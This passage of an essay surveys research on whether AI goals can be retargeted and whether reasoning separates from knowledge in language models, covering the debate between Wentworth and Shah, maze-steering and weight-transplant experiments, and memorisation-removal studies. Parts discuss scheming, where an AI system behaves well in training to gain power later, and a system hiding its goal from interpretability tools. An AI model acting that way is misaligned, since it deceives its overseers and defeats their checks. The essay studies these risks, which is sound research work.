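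If both assumptions hold, Wentworth says, retargeting eliminates the problem of *inner alignment*, getting a system to pursue the intended target rather than something that merely correlated with it in training. It doesn't solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a good target. He would not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Developers would also have to express the target in the system's own concepts, and probably repeat the procedure during training while the search was still forming.

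Finding the search may be harder than the three steps suggest. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that researchers don't really know what "search" covers, since there are probably many more kinds than the textbook examples. The Sokoban network supports this, because its search had no explicit objective to replace. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) adds that someone who knows which goal they want still has to work out how the system encodes it.

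### Where does the skill come from?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the proposal an interesting baseline in the comments on Wentworth's post, but he expected the assumption about search to be false in the systems that matter. He preferred methods that still help when interpretability tools are mediocre. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, one could point out that the other seems to be thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody could locate that system's goal.

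Another commenter, Evan Murphy, asked why Shah doubted that such systems would contain learned optimisers. Shah replied that this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also thought training would select strongly for efficiency. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't examine $10^{100}$ plans. It might examine ten, or a million, and pick the best, but then most of the work of finding a good plan is in generating those candidates.

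A rough calculation supports him. If the quality of a system's plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Examining 100,000 times as many plans therefore gains a little over 3 standard deviations. A system that generated better plans could gain as much with no extra search. Changing the criterion for choosing among plans would not change which plans the system generates.

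Wentworth answered that Shah seemed to equate search with guessing and checking. His example was A*, a standard route-finding method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. A programmer can get such a heuristic by *relaxing* the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. Suppose a search has reached a cell in the ten-by-ten maze after four steps, and the goal is five columns and three rows away. Without walls, it would need eight more steps, so any route that continues from there takes at least 12. The search explores cells with low totals first. When the goal moves, the same heuristic gives new estimates, so it depends on the maze being a grid but not on where the goal is.

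Wentworth expects a learned search to use heuristics like these, which are specific to an environment but useful for many goals. This is plausible for travel or scheduling, where the same shortages of time and money affect almost every plan. It is less clear for harder problems such as Go, where AlphaGo Zero relied on learned estimates specific to winning.

A commenter described the same problem in Stockfish, a chess program whose heuristics and tables of solved endgames would not help it pursue a goal about how many pawns it has. The commenter concluded that an AI system with a concept of human values would still have to learn to predict the long-run effects of its actions on those values. Until it did, it would compete poorly against systems with heuristics built for their own goals.

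The reply was that retargeted systems might be inefficient but still good enough, especially if developers retargeted all the most powerful ones. The first commenter thought the inefficiency would matter even under moderate competition. How much inefficiency people would tolerate depends on the AI industry as well as on how minds work, but the Stockfish example undermines retargeting in the strict sense, which requires the system to keep all its ability.

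### What would anyone replace?

Shah and Wentworth then discovered that they had been imagining different systems. In one design that Shah described, search is a subroutine, and other parts of the system choose subgoals, turn them into search problems and act on the answers. The hard part of alignment is then aligning whatever sets the subgoals, since it could give the subroutine a new problem at any moment. In the other design, the whole system searches for ways to achieve a single goal. Because it never has to pursue any other goal, Shah saw no reason why gradient descent would keep the search general when it could add shortcuts that work only for that one.

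Wentworth said he had roughly the subroutine design in mind, except that much of the subgoal selection would itself be search. Shah was puzzled about how retargeting would work in that design. He asked whether someone would replace the part that chooses goals with a fixed concept and, if that left the system just as capable, why gradient descent hadn't done the same with the concept of reward.

Wentworth answered that only the *outermost call* to the search should change. In the Oslo example, reaching Oslo is the outermost call, and finding a taxi is a call within it. Replacing Oslo with Rome would not affect the traveller's ability to set subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search in a minor role.

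They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that it would be easy, even for someone who could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be a single-minded creature quite unlike a normal person. As evidence, he described someone he knew whose job had at various times required finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. But all these tasks were subgoals of keeping a job, so they don't show that anyone could replace a person's deepest values. Wentworth himself observed that most people spend most of their time acting on habit.

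Other commenters suggested a more modest use for the same tools. If researchers could find a system's search and read its target, they could restart training whenever the target was wrong, without editing anything. That would be expensive, but it would avoid the problem with Stockfish's heuristics because the new system would learn its own heuristics. It would still fail if a system learned to hide its goal from the tools. One proposed remedy was to run the tools from the start of training, so that researchers would see a bad goal before the system could hide it.

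### Flexibility, speed and the factory farm

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect something between Wentworth's picture and Shah's. His distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and he suspects humans are somewhere in the middle.

People's flexibility is evidence that reasoning can be separated from particular goals. Given a description of an arbitrary task they have never done, people will often do a decent job at the first attempt. Carlsmith concludes that people have a reasoning engine that can serve different purposes, and he expects AI systems that match people on diverse tasks to have one too. A set of brittle heuristics wouldn't cope with so many new obstacles.

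Systems at the messy end of the spectrum have an advantage in speed because they rely on rules of thumb instead of explicit reasoning. A bond trader with the right rules will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though those rules would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Every mind has limited computing power and experience, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman systems to keep some of these local habits. Much of human behaviour also works this way. Someone may want a biscuit only when they pass the jar, and may live by "honesty is the best policy" without ever calculating whether it serves their aims.

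These habits can mix values with ability. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but he loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. Fred will probably be better at the job, because Bob will handle the animals too gently and be distracted by horror, however hard he tries.

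Bob has a good reason to do the work well, so if his goals were cleanly separate from the rest of his mind, we would expect him to do it as well as Fred. Retargeting a learned optimiser by changing only the outermost call would produce something like Bob, with a new aim and old reactions that interfere with it. If the retargeting also removed his compassion, he might work as well as Fred, but he would lose whatever skills depended on it, such as noticing when an animal is ill.

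Carlsmith doesn't claim that values always interfere this much. Spies do good work for governments they despise, and some people take jobs in hedge funds to give the money away. These cases show that people can often keep a skill while using it for an alien purpose, but they are weaker evidence of how easy it would be to install that purpose.

Carlsmith was writing about *scheming*, where an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. People who worry about scheming often imagine that gradient descent could produce it with a small change to a goal slot. If goals, habits and patterns of attention are mixed together, turning an honest system into a schemer might require changes throughout the system, and the schemer might perform worse. So the messiness that would make it harder for developers to install a good goal might also make training less likely to install a bad one by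 accident.

Lacking a retargetable search wouldn't make a system safe. Wentworth suggested that such a system might not be very dangerous, but Carlsmith points out that humans are messy and still seek power.

### Values triggered by context

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope developed with Alex Turner, describes how messy values could arise from the kind of learning in Pope's ice cream example. Repeated rewards build up *shards*, which are learned influences on behaviour that activate in particular contexts. A dog that has often been fed in the kitchen may come to like the kitchen, the sound of a tin opening and the person who opens it, without any single goal that explains all three.

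A system made of shards can still plan, but its plans serve whichever values the situation has activated. It therefore has no single stored goal that someone could replace. To change what it pursues, they would have to strengthen some shards and weaken others, and they could not expect it to pursue a goal for which it had no shard.

The theory is hard to test because a single objective can also produce behaviour that varies with context. For example, someone who wants both coffee and cake may go to whichever shop is nearer. To tell the difference, researchers need cases where the trigger affects behaviour in a way that no sensible plan would justify. Turner and his colleagues looked for such a case in a network that finds cheese in mazes.

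### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

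The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner, few steps away or close in a straight line. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even when the number of steps was the same. That looks like a trigger in the shard theorists' sense, because cheese just behind a wall is no easier to reach than cheese farther off that takes as many steps.

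This part of the evidence is weak, however. Leaving straight-line distance out of the prediction lowered its accuracy only to 81.7%, and in 4 of the 13 related networks checked, that distance had no effect or the opposite effect. The dependence on the other two distances is more reliable, but a planner that valued both the cheese and the corner might show it too.

To change where the network went, Mini and colleagues examined its activations about halfway through, where it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. They identified by eye 11 channels that were active around the cheese's position. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in 11%, so the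 channels carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

They then set one activation in one of these channels to a high value (+5.5), at the position corresponding to a square they had chosen. In several mazes, the network went to that square instead of the real cheese. In others it didn't, and it was harder to steer the network to squares far from the usual route to the top right corner.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each correct move along the shortest route to the chosen square. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long and short routes were comparable. Averaged over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Choosing at random among the network's five actions would give 0.2.

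These figures are probabilities per move, not rates of reaching the square. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow a ten-step route exactly about 1.3% of the time ($0.647^{10}$). At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It would reach the square more often than that, because it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, which the researchers took as a sign that the network also tracks cheese by means they hadn't found.

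This may not have given the network a new goal. The researchers also calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it while the network was running. The network then often behaved as if the cheese weren't there, which suggests that the edited activations represent where the cheese is, rather than how strongly the network pursues it. If so, editing them changes where the network goes without changing its goal. This distinction may matter little for a network that only moves to locations, but it would matter for a system that had to stop pursuing cheese and start pursuing something else.

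Another edit came closer to changing a preference. Mini and colleagues compared activations in an ordinary maze with those in a version whose paths reached further into the top right corner. Adding the difference drew the network more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the network avoid the corner. Subtracting the cheese difference reduced cheese-seeking, but adding it had no effect. A goal slot should allow changes in both directions. Still, the two successful edits together made the network ignore the cheese and go to the corner, so its two tendencies are at least partly separable.

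Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable. The redundancy explains why editing more channels worked better. It is also a practical problem for Wentworth's proposal, because someone who retargets one copy of a goal may leave others in place.

### Changing the weights instead

Mazes do little to encourage general planning in a network. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Many tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, the player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. The researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play, hoping that the linked tasks would encourage reasoning that could serve different goals.

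The first attempt used probes to look for goals in the agent's activations. The probes could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes trained on the raw game state did about as well, because the state often makes the next sensible task obvious. Steering the agent along the probes' directions didn't make it pursue other goals. This is fairly good evidence against a simple goal representation of the kind the probes could detect, though the agent could have stored its goals in a more complicated form.

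The second attempt changed the weights (the network's parameters). The researcher trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. The researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

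Changing so few weights looks like changing a goal slot, and some other results fit that reading. Training on the same reward several times tended to change many of the same weights. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent usually pursued both. But the further training penalised changes to the weights, which encourages small edits. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, as one would expect if the shared weights held skills or habits that both tasks require.

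The researcher concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, rather than long-range reasoning that can serve any goal. Rewarding it for gathering coal may have strengthened an existing shard, since this was useful in the original game. There was no common set of weights that could be directed at an arbitrary goal, and each new goal needed its own training run, which Wentworth's proposal was meant to avoid.

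### Do instructions already retarget language models?

A user can give an instruction-following language model a new task by typing it, without editing the model's activations. The write-up of the Craftax experiment suggests that such models may be easier to retarget than the game-playing agent, because their training text covers nearly every goal a developer might want to give them. In that respect, they resemble the person with the varied job in Wentworth's example.

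But an instruction only sets a task. The model carries it out because of whatever disposition makes it follow instructions, and that disposition would be closer to the outermost call. A model that obeys its user when asked to write a poem, and again when asked to repair software, has changed its task but not its reason for doing it. Changing the task also doesn't test whether the ability stays intact, since training rewarded the model for handling many different tasks.

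*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decodes an agent's representation of its surroundings, and its plans, from its activations during a navigation task. To test Wentworth's proposal, researchers would also have to change what they decoded. They could edit the agent to pursue an outcome that training never rewarded, leave the instruction unchanged, and compare its performance with that of a model trained for that outcome from the start. If the edited agent did nearly as well on long, unfamiliar tasks, that would be strong evidence for a goal slot. If it started towards the new outcome but planned badly, its heuristics were probably specific to its old goal, as Shah expects.

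## Can reasoning be separated from knowledge in language models?

The maze program in the first section can search any maze because its search code is separate from the map. Some researchers think a language model's reasoning could be separated from its knowledge in a similar way. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, proposed building a *cognitive core*, a model that keeps problem-solving methods but stores few facts and looks up the rest.

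Karpathy explained the idea in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks training on internet text has two unrelated effects, filling a network with knowledge and building small internal algorithms, such as those for learning from examples in a prompt. He suspects the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on what they remember and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. A language model can recite a random sequence after one or two rounds of training on it, which no person could do after a single reading. Karpathy considers people's poor memory an advantage, since it forces them to look for patterns.

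Karpathy guessed that a good cognitive core would need about a billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 2 gigabytes, or about two and a half times the information in the human genome. Patel expected it to be much smaller. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, was far better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy replied that models are so large mainly because the average internet page is rubbish, and most of their capacity goes on memorising it. He thought a much smaller model could learn to think if existing models selected better text to train it on. But he admitted that the core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head.

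That makes the proposal more plausible but harder to test, since nobody has said which facts are basic. We also need to say what counts as reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from retrieving knowledge. Retrieval means recalling information with little or no change, while reasoning means deriving something from that information by inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of changes. Most tasks require both.

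A model could reason well in this sense without pursuing any objective, so a cognitive core need not be a core optimiser. But an optimiser has to reason about the consequences of its options. If that kind of reasoning can't be separated from knowledge, the optimiser probably can't be either.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

In the ICML paper *Position*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) agree with Karpathy that knowledge and reasoning should be separate. They argue that today's models mix the two because a model trained to predict text can often succeed by learning which symbols tend to go together. From "5 + 3 = 8" and "2 + 1 = 3", it might learn that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. They cite earlier work in which models had to write Python code that counted list positions from 1, but many kept counting from 0, as Python normally does.

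Han and colleagues tested how well six models transfer what they know by giving them simple programming tasks in two deliberately strange languages, Brainf**k and Befunge. The tasks included printing a two-letter word, sorting five items and calculating a factorial, all easy in Python. Each prompt explained the language's rules and gave worked examples, but the models still averaged only 12% in Brainf**k and 29% in Befunge. With ten examples, they printed between 72% and 100% of the two-letter words in Befunge, but none could write a factorial program, and only one ever succeeded with Fibonacci numbers, in 2% of attempts. OpenAI's o1, which was trained extensively with reinforcement learning, did by far the best in Brainf**k. It printed 65.5% of the words but sorted the list correctly only 1% of the time.

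These scores show that skill in Python didn't carry over, but the reason is less clear. Brainf**k has eight commands and no named variables, so a programmer can't translate a Python sorting program line by line and has to rebuild the method from steps such as "add one to this cell" and "move to the next cell". A model might understand sorting well and still fail at this, as many human programmers would. The six models also date from 2024. The improvement on ARC-AGI-3 since then suggests that later models cope much better with unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't show whether their reasoning has become more separate from their knowledge.

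Han and colleagues propose using reward from the start to train a model to reason, beginning with artificial tasks that use a small vocabulary. The reasoning network would see only a short stretch of text at a time and learn to read from and write to a large external memory. They think this would make it easier to use the same network with new knowledge.

In support, they trained programs to play Go on a small nine-by-nine board. One learned by reward alone. Others first learned to imitate 100 top players and then trained by reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated style. The reward-only program won 66% of games against the others when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict. This is evidence that a strong tie to human examples can hold a system back, but it doesn't support separating knowledge from reasoning, because a network that learns Go by reward also acquires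 knowledge of Go, as AlphaGo Zero's did.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

If one reasoning mechanism served every subject, we might expect a model that does well on one test to do well on others. AI models show this pattern. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

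Several studies have gone further and asked how much of the variation in scores a single number for each model could account for. The answers vary a good deal:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
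| Epoch AI | at least 8 scores each | 39 in its index | about 50% |

Krakauer (2026) reports the first and third rows in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The second row comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and the last from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which left out benchmarks from before 2023.

Most of these figures are higher than the one for people, for whom a general factor accounts for nearly half of the variation. But there is an extra reason to expect a general factor in AI models, because developers improve everything at once. Suppose two models released in 2023 score 20 and 30 on mathematics, and 30 and 20 on coding. Two released in 2025 score 70 and 80 on mathematics, and 80 and 70 on coding. In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, but across all four models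 the correlation between the two subjects is 0.92.

Krakauer tried to allow for this by looking at shorter periods. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, one factor accounted for only 64%. A second factor seemed to separate models that were good at long chains of reasoning from those with broad recall. We would expect this if reasoning and knowledge were becoming less closely linked, but Krakauer warns that the result needs more data.

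Researchers don't agree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors, including one for reasoning and one for comprehension. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits these broad abilities further, for example into general language understanding and comprehension of long documents. As with people, the number of factors depends partly on which tests researchers choose, and a general factor need not come from a single mechanism.

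Even a genuine general factor would do little to answer Karpathy's question. If models with more knowledge also reason better, both abilities contribute to the same factor, and the scores can't show whether one would remain if the other were removed. Ilić and Gignac interpret their factor as general *achievement*, which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to skill at new problems.

### Does training in one subject help in others?

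Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each one, because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

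After the general factor, the largest pattern in Epoch AI's score data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models that scored highly on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, which evidently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because the pattern was barely larger than chance would produce. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though developers might spend this money even if skills transferred well.

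A more direct test is to train a model on one subject and measure its performance on others. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues did this with mathematics. They found that copies of a model trained by reward generally improved in other subjects too, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some general ability. Transfer therefore depends on how a model is trained as well as what it learns. This doesn't establish that mathematics and the other subjects share one mechanism, because training by reward may strengthen habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking an answer, or may disturb the rest of the network less.

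### Removing what a model has memorised

The best evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated comes from an experiment that changed a language model's parameters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the model used to reproduce passages from its training text, and removed them.

They did this without first identifying where each passage was stored. They used *curvature*, which is how steeply a network's prediction errors rise when its parameters are changed slightly in some direction. A direction the network uses for only one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage and none for anything else. If a change in that direction adds 100 units of error on one passage in a million, the average is 0.0001, compared with 0.5 for a direction that adds one unit on every second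 passage. So when researchers average over a lot of text, the directions that many inputs share have much higher curvature than those used for single passages.

Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on about 20 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In three of its 32 layers, they kept the components with the highest average curvature and deleted the rest. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. It also could no longer recite most of a separate set of famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the edit.

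They then tested what else the model could still do:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The logic tasks included a made-up language, similar to pig Latin, whose rules were in the prompt. The model could still apply these rules after losing nearly all its ability to recite text, which is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different components.

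The loss of arithmetic is more surprising, because Wang and colleagues' definition of reasoning includes calculation. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the model wrote the same correct working before and after the edit, ending with 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then answered 260, but the edited one answered 220. On a harder test, the edit lowered the model's mathematics score from 23.4% to 15.8% but hardly changed its computer science score.

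One explanation is that the model does arithmetic with many narrow rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found, so an edit aimed at rarely used components removes a lot of them. Merullo and colleagues also consider that the deleted components may have held a precise and sophisticated method that the model used only for calculation. In either case, the model could still plan a calculation but could no longer carry it out, so the edit did not preserve reasoning in general.

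The edit also left many facts in the model. Accuracy barely changed on common ones, such as the largest city in a country, but fell by as much as 78% on rarer ones, such as who runs a particular company. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Because the researchers changed only three layers, the experiment doesn't show how small a network could be and still do the logic tasks. They warn that further training might bring back the memorised text.

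### Do fast and slow answers separate the two?

Another approach compares what a model answers immediately with what it answers after writing out its reasoning. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) treat the immediate answer as a measure of knowledge and any improvement after reasoning as a measure of reasoning. They tested 15 models, mainly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

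Written reasoning raised accuracy most in mathematics, by an average of 19 percentage points, followed by physics (11.5) and chemistry (8.6). It made the average model slightly worse in history and political science. This makes sense, since someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed usually can't work it out.

The overall improvement depends on how often reasoning repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. If $A$ is the accuracy of the quick answers, $r_c$ the share of wrong answers that reasoning repairs, and $r_o$ the share of right answers it spoils, then

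$$\text{improvement}=r_c(1-A)-r_oA.$$

In the formula, the improvement depends on a model's initial accuracy as well as its reasoning, so it is a flawed measure of reasoning. Suppose two models both repair 36% of their wrong answers and spoil 7% of their right ones, so they reason equally well. The one that starts at 60% accuracy improves by 10.2 points, while the one that starts at 80% improves by only 1.6 because it has fewer mistakes to repair. Yang and colleagues found that larger models gained much more in knowledge than in reasoning, but part of that difference arises because larger models start with higher accuracy.

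Yang and colleagues also concluded that small models "overthink". After reasoning, the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama got 52.6% of its originally right answers wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 70-billion version. But luck could account for most of this difference. The small model's quick answers were right only 35.1% of the time, on questions with four options. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 13% of the answers and guessed another 22% correctly. Guessing again would lose three-quarters of those lucky answers, or 46% of all its right answers. The same calculation gives about 6% for the large model. Both figures are close to the measured ones, so the small model's losses may come mostly from repeated guessing rather than bad reasoning.

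A quick answer can involve reasoning as well as recall. The neural network in the chess engine Leela looks several moves ahead in a single pass through its layers, and a language model may likewise do some reasoning before it writes its first word.

### Does each have its own layers?

Yang and colleagues also conclude that knowledge is mainly in a network's lower layers and reasoning in its upper ones. Other researchers had found that some factual associations depend on the lower and middle layers, and some multi-step calculations on the upper ones. If the division were complete, engineers might hope to keep the upper layers and replace the lower ones with a reference library.

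Wang and colleagues' results make a clean division between knowledge and reasoning less likely. They fed questions from 24 benchmarks into a 7-billion-parameter model and recorded how many of the numbers in each layer were close to zero. The lower layers did not differ reliably between benchmarks that mainly required knowledge and those that mainly required reasoning, either with the original questions or after the researchers added the same word, "Answer:", to the end of each one. With the original questions, the lower layers did seem to respond differently to different benchmarks, but most of that pattern disappeared once the word was added, so it had depended largely on how the questions ended.

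Wang and colleagues found a clearer contrast with probes. On two science benchmarks that mainly required knowledge, a probe could often identify the right option from the middle and later layers before the model had written anything. On a logic benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, probes did little better than always naming the most common answer in two of the three models tested, and only moderately better in the third. This fits the idea that models recall facts within their layers but do much of their reasoning in the text they write. But that would be a difference in timing, and the same parameters could do both. Wang and colleagues didn't disable or alter any layers, and they say their results can't establish causation.

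Their study also gives a reason to be careful with scores on reasoning tests. They changed some multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Someone who had worked out the original answer would notice that it was missing. Most models did much worse on these questions, although adding "none of the above" as a wrong option made little difference. The models had evidently been getting some answers by picking the most plausible option. Some relied on this less when they wrote out their reasoning, but they didn't stop entirely.

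### Forgetting 15 cities

In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) claim to have gone beyond observing the two abilities and started to distil a "pure neural logic core". They trained a half-billion-parameter model to forget which countries 15 cities are in. The training penalised the model for giving the right country from memory and rewarded it for finding the country in a supplied text. It also used a probe to detect which city's country the model was representing, and adjusted the model until the probe failed.

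The training met its own objective. The model went from recalling all 15 facts to recalling none, and it still answered every question correctly when given the text. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 possibilities.

The evidence that forgetting improved the model's logic is its answers to two school mathematics problems. The edited model set out its working under headings such as "Step 1", while the original wrote ordinary sentences. The original had already solved both problems correctly, and Peng and colleagues report no overall score for mathematics. They suggest that forgetting facts frees capacity for reasoning. But recording which of about 200 countries each of 15 cities is in takes only about 115 bits, and the model's parameters take up 8 billion bits. Freeing so little space is very unlikely to change how a model does mathematics.

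Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the training might have made the model wordier, and that the facts could survive in a form their probe can't detect. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on a text for a few facts it used to recall, but it falls far short of showing that a logic core remains when the facts are gone.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

One could train a small network that never learns facts, instead of stripping them from a large model. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has only a few million parameters and no knowledge of language. It solves the original kind of ARC puzzle, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The network drafts an answer and revises it many times, using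 the same parameters each time. It did better on these puzzles than some language models thousands of times its size.

This is evidence that a network doesn't need much knowledge of the world to solve puzzles that people find quite abstract. But ARC Prize's analysis of a similar earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, suggests a more mundane explanation. When ARC Prize replaced that system's two connected modules, which worked at different speeds, with an ordinary network of similar size, performance hardly changed. Repeatedly revising the answer and training on many altered copies of the puzzles, with colours swapped or grids rotated, mattered much more. Most of the score came from training on the example grids of the puzzles the system was tested on, and training on other puzzles added little.

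The general parts were therefore the training procedure and the method of revising a draft, both of which can be described in a few sentences. The parameters held what the network had learned about particular puzzles. The general parts are more like the short program that fills in a maze table than like Karpathy's cognitive core, which would have to handle a new kind of problem without first being trained on examples of it.

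### Could reasoning depend on the facts?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke finds the idea of a cognitive core exciting but doubts that it will work. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, he points out how good small models have become. GPT-3, which probably had 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, while a Gemma model 58 times smaller scores about 65%. He credits much of this improvement to *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than only from the word that came next. However, MMLU tests a lot of general knowledge, so these scores don't show that small models have kept reasoning and discarded facts.

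Goedecke has two main worries. The first is that people learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it more widely, so a model that forgot the examples might lose the technique too. The second is that good reasoning may also need broad concepts that don't fit into a small network. He describes research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a larger model also had patterns for "animal" and "pet".

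Merullo and colleagues' experiment counts against the strongest version of the first worry. Their model lost hundreds of memorised passages and many obscure facts without becoming worse at logic. But the edit spared common facts and whatever the model had learned from examples that resemble one another. If a million worked examples had taught the model to reason by elimination, the components those examples shared would have had high average curvature, and the edit would have kept those components. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning doesn't need rare facts, a conclusion Karpathy and Goedecke could both accept.

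On the second worry, the evidence favours small models more than Goedecke suggests, at least where a question supplies most of the information needed to answer it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, written reasoning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score by 22.3 points but lowered its overall score across all subjects. Wang and colleagues found that knowledge scores rose more reliably with model size than reasoning scores did. The larger Gemma 3 models, for example, scored much higher than the smaller ones on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. Models of different sizes may also differ in their training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to size.

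Training can improve reasoning without adding parameters. Yang and colleagues tested models including two with 32 billion parameters each, an ordinary Qwen model and QwQ, which its developers had trained to reason. Their quick answers were about equally accurate, but reasoning corrected 54.6% of QwQ's wrong answers, compared with 33.9% of the ordinary model's. We wouldn't expect such a large gap if reasoning were simply a by-product of how much a model knows.

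These tests all use short questions, and a small model might struggle more with long projects, where it has to recognise what it needs to look up. A doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact could find the interaction in a reference book in seconds, but she has no reason to open it. A model with few facts would often be in her position. It could check every pair of drugs as a precaution, but the number of possible checks grows very quickly, as the number of plans does in a search without heuristics. The need to recognise what to look up is a stronger reason to keep knowledge in the network than the one Karpathy gives, because it affects whether the model looks up the right thing as well as how quickly it gets an answer.

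Producing a cognitive core might also take a lot of knowledge, even if the core itself held little. Karpathy expects developers to use intelligent models to choose its training text, then distil it from a much better model. The large models would supply the core's training signal, as millions of searches did for AlphaGo Zero's network. The finished core could run on a phone, but developers would first have to build a much larger model that knew a great deal.

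## Are trained restraints separate from capability?

Karpathy's cognitive core would hold few facts, but its developers would still want it to refuse some requests and not exceed its authority. In the maze from the first section, a programmer can delete the rule against entering cell 37 without making the search worse. Nobody can yet locate the equivalent rule in a trained network. Researchers instead study how well restraints carry over to new situations, and how further training affects restraints and abilities.

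### Does anything correct a wrong goal?

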